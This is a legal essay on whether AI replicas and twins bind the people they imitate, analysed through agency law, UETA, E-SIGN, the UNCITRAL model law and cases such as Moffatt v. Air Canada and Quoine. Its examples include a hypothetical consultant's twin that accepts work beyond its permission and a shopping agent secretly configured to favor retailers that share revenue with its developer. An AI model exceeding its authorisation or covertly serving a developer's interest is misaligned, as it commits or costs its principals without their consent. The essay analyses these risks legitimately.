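# Limits on the Authority of AI Replicas of Real People

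## AI replicas of people and the law of acting for another

An AI replica is software that reproduces the likeness, voice, manner or judgment of a real person. Some replicas provide only a face or a voice. Others hold conversations, and some people have started to let them answer questions and attend meetings in their place. A replica that talks to others in someone's name will eventually produce a sentence that sounds like a promise, such as one about a price or a delivery date. That sentence may or may not commit the person the replica imitates, and when it goes further than that person wanted, somebody has to bear the loss.

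The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as a broker who sells a house, a purchasing manager who orders steel or a friend who phones the caterer. Courts developed its rules for human agents, long before software could produce a passable imitation of a person from a decade of their emails. People disagree about how well the rules fit software, but they mostly argue in the terms of agency law.

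In this section, the *represented person* is the real person whom a replica imitates. The *operator* is whoever runs the replica, which may be the represented person or someone else, such as an employer or a film producer. The *provider* is the company that supplies the software, and the *counterparty* is the person or business that deals with the replica.

### Three arrangements

In December 2026 the production company First Line Films released a three-minute clip from its historical film *As Deep as the Grave*, with an AI-generated Val Kilmer playing a priest. Kilmer had taken the role years earlier but was too ill to film it, and he died in 2025. According to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026), the filmmakers say that his estate approved the project, received payment and contributed materials for the re-creation. The AI Kilmer is a likeness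 replica that people watch but do not negotiate with, and its operator is First Line Films, not the person it represents.

A *twin* is a replica that converses or decides as its person would. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of Circle, a company that issues digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, originally trained an AI system on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal company messages to help him write drafts. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), the results impressed him so much that he let the bot talk to his more than 1,000 employees, because he can't meet with everyone himself. Allaire is both the represented person and the operator, though Circle is arguably an operator too, since the twin talks to Circle's staff, presumably about Circle's business.

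The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026) mentions chief executives and Harvard professors who are making doubles like Allaire's. Recruitment may be the next use. Stoller's *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin to the first interview* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Eightfold AI wants to change the recruiter's first screening call. Such calls often touch on salary and start dates, so a candidate's twin could come close to making commitments within minutes.

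The third arrangement is a *personal agent*, which carries out tasks for a user without imitating anyone. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes one called Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. Comet logged into users' Amazon accounts at their direction, browsed products and completed purchases. The user is the operator and Perplexity is the provider. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against Comet, reasoning that it had the user's permission to enter the account but not Amazon's. The case is about access to Amazon's computers and leaves open whether a shopper has to pay for something that Comet should not have bought.

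*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates such mistakes with two hypothetical cases. In one, a user asks software to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora. In the other, a business owner's sales software sells a product for half its value. The paper also mentions a real case similar to the second, in which a chief executive's AI customer service tools quoted wrong prices and he honored them. The law may not have required him to, but a business that wants to keep its customers will often honor such prices without asking a lawyer.

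### How far a twin goes

*Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI twin as a system that uses machine learning and generative AI to infer and reproduce key aspects of one individual, such as knowledge, personality, values, appearance and ways of speaking. The paper distinguishes twins by identity from other AI systems, such as assistants and agents, which may book a concert ticket or write code but represent nobody in particular. Its examples of twins include DigiDan, a language model trained on the writings of the late philosopher Daniel Dennett, and a twin of the diplomat Vygaudas Ušackas that answers questions about international affairs.

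They place twins on a spectrum with four stages:

- *Imitation* copies the surface, meaning voice, looks or style. It takes very little material: fifteen to twenty seconds of speech will do for a convincing voice clone, and a few selfies for a face.
- *Simulation* models how the person would probably reason and what they would prefer, usually from their writings or life history.
- *Emulation* adds action. The twin starts to manage tasks, write to people and deal with other computer systems on the person's behalf.
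- *Replication* aims at continuity of the person's identity and lived experience, perhaps even after death. Jurcys and colleagues call it aspirational and ethically fraught.

Jurcys and colleagues use "AI twin" for all four stages, including bare voice clones and avatars. In the narrower sense, a twin is a replica that converses or decides as its person would, which covers only simulation and emulation. A twin can move along the spectrum as it takes in more data and gains more freedom to act. They warn that a chatbot that now only imitates someone's tone may later negotiate agreements, and that other people may treat what it does as authoritative.

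That warning seems right, but the spectrum has a weakness when applied to contracts, because it combines how closely a system resembles its person with how much the system can do. A system can have one without the other. The AI Kilmer closely resembles its subject but can do nothing for him, while Comet can spend money but resembles nobody. The step from simulation to emulation matters most for contracts, because that is when the twin gets access to a calendar, an email account or a payment card. Even then, access doesn't give the twin authority to act, just as knowing the combination of a safe doesn't give a clerk authority to lend out what's inside.

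Jurcys and colleagues mainly want the law to recognize people as the owners of their own twins. They argue partly that if people lack real control over the making or use of their twins, it becomes unclear who answers for the effects on third parties. Ownership may be a good remedy when companies hoard personal data. But it would not settle whether a client talking to a twin on a call has a deal, because even someone who owns a twin outright still has to decide what it may agree to.

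### Principal, agent and counterparty

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, excerpted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Its restatements summarize judge-made law and don't have the force of statutes, but courts rely on them. The institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports that the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit did so that year in a dispute over whether homeowners had accepted terms printed on shingle packages that their roofers opened.

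Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person, the *principal*, shows assent that another person, the *agent*, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCS* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives the example of a student who hands a rental application to the manager of an apartment building. The manager checks it and accepts the student as a tenant, which makes the building's owner the student's landlord even if the two have never met. The owner is the principal, the manager is the agent, and the student is the counterparty ("third party" in the Restatement).

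An agent agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. A dry cleaner who cleans a student's suit before a job interview provides her a service for a fee, but he is not her agent because he has not agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. Control needn't be constant or detailed, but the principal must at least have the right to set the goal.

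Courts judge assent from outward signs. Kleinberger's example is Henry II of England, who cried out in front of his barons for someone to rid him of the Archbishop of Canterbury. Four of them killed the archbishop. Henry later protested that he had never meant it, but under agency law his private meaning is irrelevant because the barons could reasonably take his words as assent.

The purpose of agency law is commercial. If counterparties could not hold a principal to what the agent had promised, they would insist on dealing with the principal directly, and agents would be of little use.

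Kleinberger argues that a machine or computer program cannot be a legal agent, even when it works as an intermediary. He calls the statutory term *electronic agent*, which means a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, an oxymoron in agency law. Frankfurt Kurnit also expects courts to refuse to treat AI systems as independent legal actors, and to ask whether the human or company that deployed the system authorized what it did. Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to software, and instead use that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. The word "authority" therefore applies to a twin only by analogy. The useful questions are what the person behind the twin permitted and what that person led others to believe.

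### Actual authority

Under section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* when, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, based on what the principal has said or shown to the agent. The counterparty's state of mind is irrelevant. A test based on an agent's reasonable belief is hard to apply to a program, which is one reason the analogy between AI replicas and agents is imperfect.

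Actual authority can be *express*. A research scientist tells his lab manager to get an around-the-clock maintenance contract for the electron microscope and says he doesn't care what it costs. When the manager signs one with a service company, the contract binds the scientist as if he had signed it himself.

Actual authority can also be *implied*, because people don't spell out every step when they give instructions. Section 2.02 extends actual authority to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of a courier who has to drive a package across the country. The courier may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, because the delivery requires it, but may not sell a house.

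In harder cases, an agent has authority to make a deal but not to accept every term the other side puts into it. Suppose that Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement. But suppose that the seller is Paul's old school bully, who has added a clause that sends any claim over the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, since a reasonable person would not take a request to buy books as permission to give up a trial over something unrelated. The example is modeled on a 2018 case about a hospital whose admission paperwork contained an agreement to arbitrate. An attorney who handled taxes and estate plans had signed it, and the court held that the attorney lacked authority to do so.

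People can also give authority by staying silent. In another of Kleinberger's examples, the mechanics at a service station have for years given regular customers 10 percent off major jobs. The owner never approved this, but she knew about it and let it go on, so the mechanics have actual authority to offer the discount. If she then tells them to stop, they lose that authority, because an express instruction always overrides an implied permission.

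Frankfurt Kurnit applies the ideas of express and implied authority to AI agents. A user's command or a permission setting could be evidence of express authority. Implied authority could arise where a user has repeatedly let the software perform a type of task without intervening, which is a risk for users who rarely check what their software has done.

### Apparent authority

An agent can bind a principal even without actual authority. Under section 2.03, *apparent authority* exists when a counterparty reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that both kinds of authority rest on a reasonable belief that comes from the principal's conduct, but actual authority depends on the agent's belief and apparent authority on the counterparty's.

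Kleinberger gives the example of an art collector who writes to an auction house that a certain broker will bid for him at the next sale. The broker has often bid more than $50,000 for this collector. This time the collector privately tells the broker not to go above $25,000 on any item. If the broker bids $40,000, he breaks his instructions, but the collector still has to pay because the auction house had his letter and no way of knowing about the limit.

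An employer can show others that someone has authority by giving him a job, just as it can by sending them a letter. Suppose a dry-cleaning shop puts Ralph behind the counter but forbids him to promise any garment in less than two working days. Ralph promises a customer that her suit will be ready tomorrow. The shop will probably have to honor the promise, because counter clerks commonly tell customers when clothes will be ready, and next-day service is not unusual in the trade.

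But the appearance of authority has to come from the principal. If a salesman with no connection to the Acme Burial Insurance Company shows you an Acme brochure he printed himself, and you sign a form and pay him $100, you have no claim on Acme, even if you were reasonable to believe him. Acme did nothing to make you believe him. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, likewise provides that apparent agency can never arise from the alleged agent's acts alone. It also requires that the counterparty relied on the appearance to their own detriment. The Restatement doesn't require this, though many states do, and Kleinberger doubts that the difference matters much in practice, since people who have lost nothing rarely sue.

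The counterparty's belief that the agent has authority must also be reasonable. In *Streetman v. Benchmark Bank*, a Texas credit dispute that Kleinberger cites, a loan officer had promised a couple that the bank would honor "all overdrafts". The couple knew that banks have lending limits, so the court held that they could not reasonably believe the officer had authority to make such a promise. If something about a promise looks odd, the counterparty has to ask the principal before relying on it.

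The doctrine rests on a choice about which of two fairly blameless people should lose money. The law puts the loss on the principal when the principal could have prevented the misunderstanding and the counterparty wasn't careless.

Finally, a principal who learns of an unauthorized act can approve it afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The principal can do this in words or by knowingly keeping the act's benefits, and is then bound as if the act had been authorized from the start.

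### How authority ends

Sections 3.06 to 3.10 of the Restatement list the ways actual authority ends. It can end because the agent or the principal dies, the principal loses legal capacity, or an agreed end date arrives. It can also end because circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer want the act done. The principal can also revoke the authority, even after promising not to, with narrow exceptions for powers that secure a debt and for certain shareholder proxies. A principal who breaks such a promise may owe damages, but the revocation still takes effect once the agent has notice of it.

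Several of these rules are hard to apply to AI replicas because they depend on notice. For instance, a principal's death ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. That makes sense for a human agent, who will hear the news and stop, but an AI replica will go on answering in the dead person's voice until somebody switches it off.

Under Section 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has power to act. Suppose a landlord fires her building manager with immediate effect and mails a letter to every tenant. The next morning, before the letter arrives, a tenant gives his rent to the former manager, who accepts it. The tenant's rent counts as paid because he knew the manager as the person who collected it and nobody had told him otherwise.

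Kleinberger calls this "lingering" apparent authority. How long it lasts depends on the size of the transaction and the time since the principal last vouched for the agent. As either grows, the counterparty ought to check more. A twin's owner can withdraw a permission in a settings menu in a few seconds, but a client who got an email last month saying "just ask my twin" may not know that the permission is gone.

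### Permission to imitate and permission to promise

A *likeness license* is permission to use someone's face, voice or manner, so the person or their estate can't object to uses that the license covers. Authority to contract lets one person's words create debts and duties for another. Either can exist without the other. The collector's broker can spend the collector's money without resembling him. First Line Films can put Kilmer's face on a screen, but if its AI Kilmer offered every viewer a signed photograph, nothing in the deal that ABC News describes would oblige the estate to send any. Kilmer himself can no longer be anyone's principal, because under section 3.04 a person can act through an agent only if they would have the capacity to act in person.

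With a living person the line takes more care. The Australian footballer Cristian Volpato licensed a digital twin through a company named Callandor, according to Blake (2026), in *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights*, and the package covers his likeness, voice, movement patterns and performance data. Brands check a planned campaign against permissions that Volpato has already set, and an approved campaign needs no fresh negotiation. Callandor describes itself as a licensing agent, so it may well have power to commit Volpato to a campaign inside those limits. If so, that power belongs to Callandor. The digital Volpato in the advertisement has none, however much it talks. (Performers' unions have negotiated their own terms for consent to replicas.)

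One reason people might confuse the two is that a human agent is visibly a different person from the principal, while a twin is not. When a broker bids at an auction, the auction house can see that he is not the collector, which reminds it that he is acting for someone else, perhaps with a limit. When the collector bids in person, nobody asks about his authority, because people need no one's permission to commit themselves. A twin looks like the principal, so the question of its authority may never come up. Whether a counterparty is entitled to rely on that resemblance is a separate and harder question.

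The owner can get confused as well. Setting up a twin might mean uploading recordings, approving the voice and connecting a calendar, all in one afternoon. Every step feels like an improvement to the twin, so the owner may not notice that the last one, unlike the others, lets it act in the owner's name.

The subtlest confusion comes from accuracy. If a twin says exactly what its person would have said, it is tempting to conclude that the person has, in effect, agreed. A 2008 Delaware case that Kleinberger discusses, *Dweck v. Nasser*, looks at first like support for this. Nasser's longtime lawyer and close friend, Shiboleth, settled a lawsuit for him. Nasser then refused to sign. Shiboleth testified that Nasser used to tell him to do what he understood or wanted, and that the two had communicated that way for twenty years. The court found implied actual authority. (A later order vacated the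 decision, after the winning side moved to withdraw its opposition to the appeal.)

Shiboleth had authority to settle because Nasser had told him to, had let him speak in his name, and had said that he would sign whatever agreement Shiboleth presented. Their long friendship helped to show what those instructions meant, but knowing Nasser's mind would not have been enough without them. Similarly, a twin that predicts its owner perfectly has no authority to close a deal until the owner gives it permission.

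### The consultant's twin

In this example, a self-employed consultant runs a twin to deal with clients. The consultant is both the represented person and the operator, and has allowed the twin only to answer questions and book meetings.

On a video call, a client asks the consultant's AI twin for a report by the 30th and offers $8,000. The twin agrees, though the consultant would have asked for $12,000.

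The client expects a report on the 30th and a bill for $8,000, but the consultant has not personally agreed to either and never expressly allowed the twin to accept work or set a price. The facts don't establish what the consultant told the client about the twin beforehand, whether the client knew a twin was on the call, whether the consultant had carried out without complaint earlier jobs that the twin accepted, or what the consultant does on finding out.

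## The view that a replica is a tool and its user is bound by what it does

The simplest answer to the consultant's problem is that the twin is the consultant's equipment. When someone emails an offer, nobody asks whether the mail program had authority to send it. On the tool view, whoever deploys a twin is likewise responsible for what it produces, including a promise to write a report for $8,000.

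Deborah DeMott argues for treating such software as a tool in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). She was the sole reporter, or lead drafter, of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), a review of the article, quotes her description of the software as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". DeMott adds that the software is not the common-law agent of either.

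### Why a tool cannot be an agent

DeMott starts from the requirement that agency be a relationship between two persons. The agent owes the principal loyalty and is liable for losses it causes to the principal or to outsiders, so it needs assets. Software has no assets and cannot owe anybody loyalty. Becoming more capable doesn't make it a person either because, as Mik points out, legislatures decide who has legal personality, and passing the Turing test does not confer it.

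If the software isn't an agent, how independently it works makes no legal difference, and its user is the only person on that side of the deal.

The user here is the operator, who need not be the person the replica imitates. Suppose a film producer runs a replica of an actor, and the replica phones a caterer and orders lunch for 200. On the tool view, the producer owes for the lunch and the actor owes nothing, because the actor wasn't using the tool. The view is harder to apply to Jeremy Allaire's twin, which has two possible operators.

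The view also puts the risk in a sensible place. A client who talks to a twin can't see its instructions or tell whether it is working properly. The operator chose the software, set it up and enjoys the hours it saves. If operators could disown whatever their software did wrong, they would keep the good bargains and hand back the bad ones. (DeMott would also let counterparties invoke apparent authority, which Mik thinks redundant if the tool's user is liable anyway.)

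### What the twin knows

DeMott warns about a side effect of calling software an agent. The law generally treats a principal as knowing whatever the agent knows, if the information relates to the agent's duties. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this *imputation* a quintessential legal fiction. DeMott (2003) explains in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that it applies when the principal's rights or obligations toward a third party depend on whether the principal knew a fact.

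The fiction that a principal knows whatever their agent knows is tolerable with a human agent, partly because one person can read only so much. A twin can process a decade of emails in a few hours. Suppose a client tells the consultant's twin, forty minutes into a call, that a bank will use the report to decide on a loan. If the twin were an agent, a court could treat the consultant as knowing about the bank from that moment, and a careless figure in the report might cost the consultant much more. By the same reasoning, the court could treat the consultant as knowing every material fact the twin had processed, and perhaps whatever it could have inferred.

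DeMott sees some appeal in imputation, which would simplify litigation because outsiders usually struggle to prove what a company knew. Mik is warier, because courts developed the doctrine for knowledge in human brains, and nobody can easily extract what a neural network "knows" from its weights, the numbers set during training. Operators have good reason to prefer the word "tool" if imputation would treat them as knowing everything in the twin's files.

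### The American statutes, step by step

American statutes have treated software as a tool for a quarter of a century. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for the states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, so that contracts wouldn't fail merely because they were electronic. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

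Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without an individual's review. The consultant's twin fits this definition. In their comment on it, the drafters call such a program a tool of the person who uses it, and say that person is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own.

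Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters count the acts of a person's electronic agents as the person's own. They give the example of a computer that someone has programmed to reorder goods when inventory reaches certain levels. Its purchase order is attributable to that person, just as one typed by hand would be. Because the section covers records, it would apply to words spoken on a video call only if there were a recording or transcript, which a twin will usually leave.

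Section 14 then deals with whether a contract can form at all. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), which enacts the section in that state, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, including when the individual voluntarily does something, such as clicking a button, that they have reason to know will lead the program to complete the deal. The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that there is no contract because no human intended one at that moment. In their view, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

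Under these sections, the twin's words count as the consultant's, and the consultant can't object merely because no human was on the call. But UETA doesn't settle whether the consultant owes a report. Under Section 9, the effect of an attributed record depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law, and the drafters insist that UETA is not a general contracting statute. They also wrote in their prefatory note that the actions of these machines "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. Supporters of the tool view can cite that sentence, but the enacted text doesn't go quite that far.

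The owner of a twin also can't ignore messages sent to it just because it is a tool. Under section 15, a message counts as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for messages of that kind, even if no individual is aware of it. Receipt doesn't mean the recipient knows about the message, but it can matter when a contract sets a deadline for giving notice.

Congress passed its own statute, E-SIGN, in 2000. The relevant provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN contains no test for when an action is attributable, so a court has to find one in UETA or in the ordinary law of contract and agency. E-SIGN therefore doesn't establish that any particular operator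 is bound by a contract its software made.

The U.S. Code defines an electronic agent as one that acts without human review at the time of the action, so a consultant who reads the day's transcripts every evening is still using one. E-SIGN's rule has exceptions, including wills, adoption, divorce and notices of eviction from a main home, so it would not support a twin's attempt to rewrite its owner's will.

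### Whose errors does section 10 forgive?

Section 10 of UETA seems at first to offer the consultant a way out. It lets an individual avoid the effect of an error in an automated transaction if the other side's electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, return or destroy anything received because of it, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't waive this right by contract.

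However, the error must be the individual's own, made while dealing with somebody else's program. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering widgets from a supplier's twin, and the twin never asks for confirmation, the customer may be able to avoid being bound by the order. If the supplier's twin makes the error, the supplier can't use this rule. UETA's drafters call that a system error and leave it to two other rules.

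One exception applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors, even one as simple as a callback. Suppose the consultant and the client have agreed to confirm every price by phone. If the consultant follows the procedure but the client skips a call that would have revealed the error, the consultant can avoid the deal. Without such an agreement, the consultant has to rely on the general law of mistake.

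Section 10 also may not apply at all, because it covers changes and errors that occur in transmission between the parties. If a twin quotes $8,000 and the client receives that figure, there was no transmission error. The section mostly protects people from other people's software, so it does little for an operator whose own software made the mistake.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt more directly with software that behaves unexpectedly. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

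Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines who an automated system's action is attributed to. Otherwise it is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The guide lists factors for identifying the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If Allaire's twin promised a Circle engineer a bigger budget, Circle's business would benefit, which would be a reason to treat the company as the user.

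As in UETA, attribution is only a first step, and other law determines what follows from it. But countries can also choose to enact Article 8, which lets the user disown some of what the system did. The counterparty can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the counterparty knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

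Under the guide, an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had they known of it from the start. The rule covers bugs, outside interference, and strange results from a system that works as designed.

The second condition protects the counterparty. If a twin sells its owner's car for $1, the buyer can hardly claim to have thought that the owner expected it. If it sells a $12,000 car for $10,500, the buyer will probably think the price is good and not question whether the owner expected it.

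Parties can agree to depart from Article 8, so businesses may prefer to write their own rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, a traveler could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date, even after flying. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied within days, but Air Canada refused. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page stating that the discount didn't apply after travel. An airline representative admitted that the answer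 contained "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. It did not explain why. The argument would be odd even for a human employee, since companies are regularly held responsible for what their staff tell customers.

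Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt, he found, had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another. Rivers awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

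The case supports the tool view's central claim that a business can't escape responsibility by blaming its software, but it is weaker authority on contracts than its fame suggests. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. He didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare. The difference had little effect on the damages, because he calculated them from what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. It could matter more for the consultant, because a client who wants the report by the 30th wouldn't get it from a ruling that someone gave careless information.

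### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned actual contracts and much more money. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also did most of the routine buying and selling that kept its market active. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program could no longer read outside prices, and the exchange's list of open orders shrank.

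Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it, so it bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had written its software and set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the order list was nearly empty. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, the two traders' accounts paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

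Quoine argued that the contracts were void for *unilateral mistake*, a doctrine under which one party's error can undo a deal if the other party knew about the error. But no human on either side had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at how the programs worked. Both were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so their behavior could be traced to the people who wrote them. The majority therefore asked what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, and whether he had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it and meaning to profit from that.

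The trial judge had found that he hadn't. Boonen chose the price mainly to keep his software running and protect his firm if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the traders had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but had made no mistake about the terms. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost its claim for breach of trust.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what Boonen, or any honest trader, would have thought on learning the actual circumstances. There was good evidence of this, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them shouldn't commit people to a result that anyone would immediately recognize as a malfunction.

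Mance's approach seems better suited to twins. The majority's test depends on finding a programmer whose thinking explains the price, and nobody programmed the consultant's twin to accept $8,000. The provider's engineers trained a general model and had never heard of this client. The consultant uploaded some old emails and connected a calendar, but neither the consultant nor the engineers had ever thought of that price.

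### Software that its user cannot predict

UETA assumes that an electronic agent can perform only within its preset programming. Its commentary acknowledges that AI might one day learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions. It suggests that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly, but doesn't explain how. The trial judge in *Quoine* also expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The majority's reasoning was explicitly about deterministic programs.

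The drafters' inventory computer shows why the old assumption mattered. Its owner decides in advance to buy more stock when the shelves are nearly empty, and the machine only carries out that decision, so the owner's intention is easy to find in the settings. The consultant intended the twin to answer questions and book meetings, and a twin that accepts a job has gone against that intention. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. Clear instructions that the software does not follow would seem to show even less.

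Unlike a hammer, a twin may also serve someone besides its user. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who configures a shopping agent to favor retailers that share their revenue with the developer, through settings the user never sees. When a developer does this, holding the user to every purchase looks much harsher than it did for the inventory computer. The user may have a claim against the developer, but the retailer still expects to be paid.

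A defender of the tool view can answer that unpredictability is a reason to hold the operator responsible, because the operator chose to use software whose output is sometimes surprising, while the client only attended a meeting. UNCITRAL starts from the same idea, that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output. This is a good argument about who should pay for an accident, but it is less convincing as an account of agreement, because it would hold people to bargains that neither they nor anyone working for them had in mind. American law hasn't settled the matter, and Frankfurt Kurnit expects no single answer to fit every case.

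### What the law of mistake can undo

Defenders can also point out that this view need not bind users to their software's absurd promises. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal cites, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The buyer knew the trade and could not reasonably have believed that the sellers meant the offer, so the court did not hold them to it. The same reasoning should apply if the consultant's twin agreed to write the report for $8, and Article 8 would lead to the same result in a country that had enacted it.

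These remedies work best when the error is obvious. A twin's errors often won't be, because its makers build it to sound like a particular sensible person. A gap like the one between $8,000 and $12,000 is common in ordinary negotiations, so the client couldn't tell from the price that something had gone wrong.

The reasoning in *Quoine* creates another difficulty. The consultant had no belief about the price to be mistaken about, but wrongly assumed that the twin would stick to questions and bookings. That closely resembles the traders' assumption that the exchange would work properly, which the majority did not accept as a mistake about the terms. A court that followed Mance would be more flexible but would still require an error that anyone would recognize at once.

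Article 8 at least sets the right test, which is whether the consultant could have expected the twin to accept work. The consultant might say no, because they never allowed it to. The client might reply that everyone knows these systems sometimes overstep. Even if the consultant wins that argument, the second condition remains, and it depends on what the client knew or should have known about the twin's limits.

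On the tool view, the consultant owes the report by the 30th and can bill only $8,000, because the consultant put the twin on the call. It doesn't matter that the consultant privately limited the twin to questions and meetings, unless the client knew, or should have known, that the twin wasn't supposed to take on work.

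## The view that agency law's limits on authority should apply

Supporters of the agency view think software should bind a person only within limits like those on a human agent, even though software isn't a legal person. Suppose the consultant had sent a human assistant to the video call, with permission only to answer questions and book meetings. If the assistant had agreed to the $8,000 report, the consultant probably wouldn't owe it, unless the consultant had led the client to think the assistant could accept work. On the tool view, the consultant does owe the report because the consultant used software instead, and supporters of the agency view find that difference hard to justify.

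Under the tool view, a program's promise binds its user unless the counterparty knew or should have known that something was wrong, whereas under the agency view it binds nobody unless the counterparty can show that the principal gave permission or did something that made it look as if they had. This difference matters most in deals like the consultant's, where the price is ordinary and the client has no reason to be suspicious.

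DeMott objects that software can't be an agent because it can't owe anyone loyalty. This objection is about legal status, so a court could accept it and still apply agency law's limits on authority by analogy. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes roughly this approach, treating AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attributing their conduct to human principals through existing doctrines, including agency.

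The Restatement's comment describes programs as instrumentalities of their users "at present". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that this wording leaves room for a different rule later. He quotes the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who argues that agency law already allows for agents who have discretion and sometimes act directly against their instructions. The tool analogy fits such cases poorly, because people don't give instructions to tools.

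### Why delegating to software resembles hiring someone

Kolt uses agency law to analyze AI agents but doesn't examine whether courts should apply it to them directly. Still, his account of what goes wrong when people delegate is a good argument for taking the limits seriously. He borrows an idea from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed giving an AI agent $100,000 and telling it to earn $1 million within months by trading on an online retail site. A user who gives that instruction hasn't said which platform to use, what to sell or how to advertise, so the agent has to decide, and the user ends up with many decisions they didn't make.

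Users also know less than they need to. An employer can't be sure of a candidate's abilities before hiring or easily check the work afterwards, a problem economists call *information asymmetry*. Similarly, the consultant can't tell in advance how the twin will handle a client who bargains hard, and can't learn from a transcript whether the client would have paid more. A human agent has a duty to tell the principal important facts. Kolt thinks it reasonable to expect the same of AI agents, though here too it is hard to establish what they know.

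An agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty. The agent must act for the principal's benefit, which rules out taking secret commissions, helping the other side and misusing confidential information. One purpose of this duty is to save the principal from having to list every prohibition. The consultant, for example, shouldn't need to tell their twin not to reveal that the consultant is short of work this month. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but they can still fail their users through incompetence or because a profit-seeking company built them.

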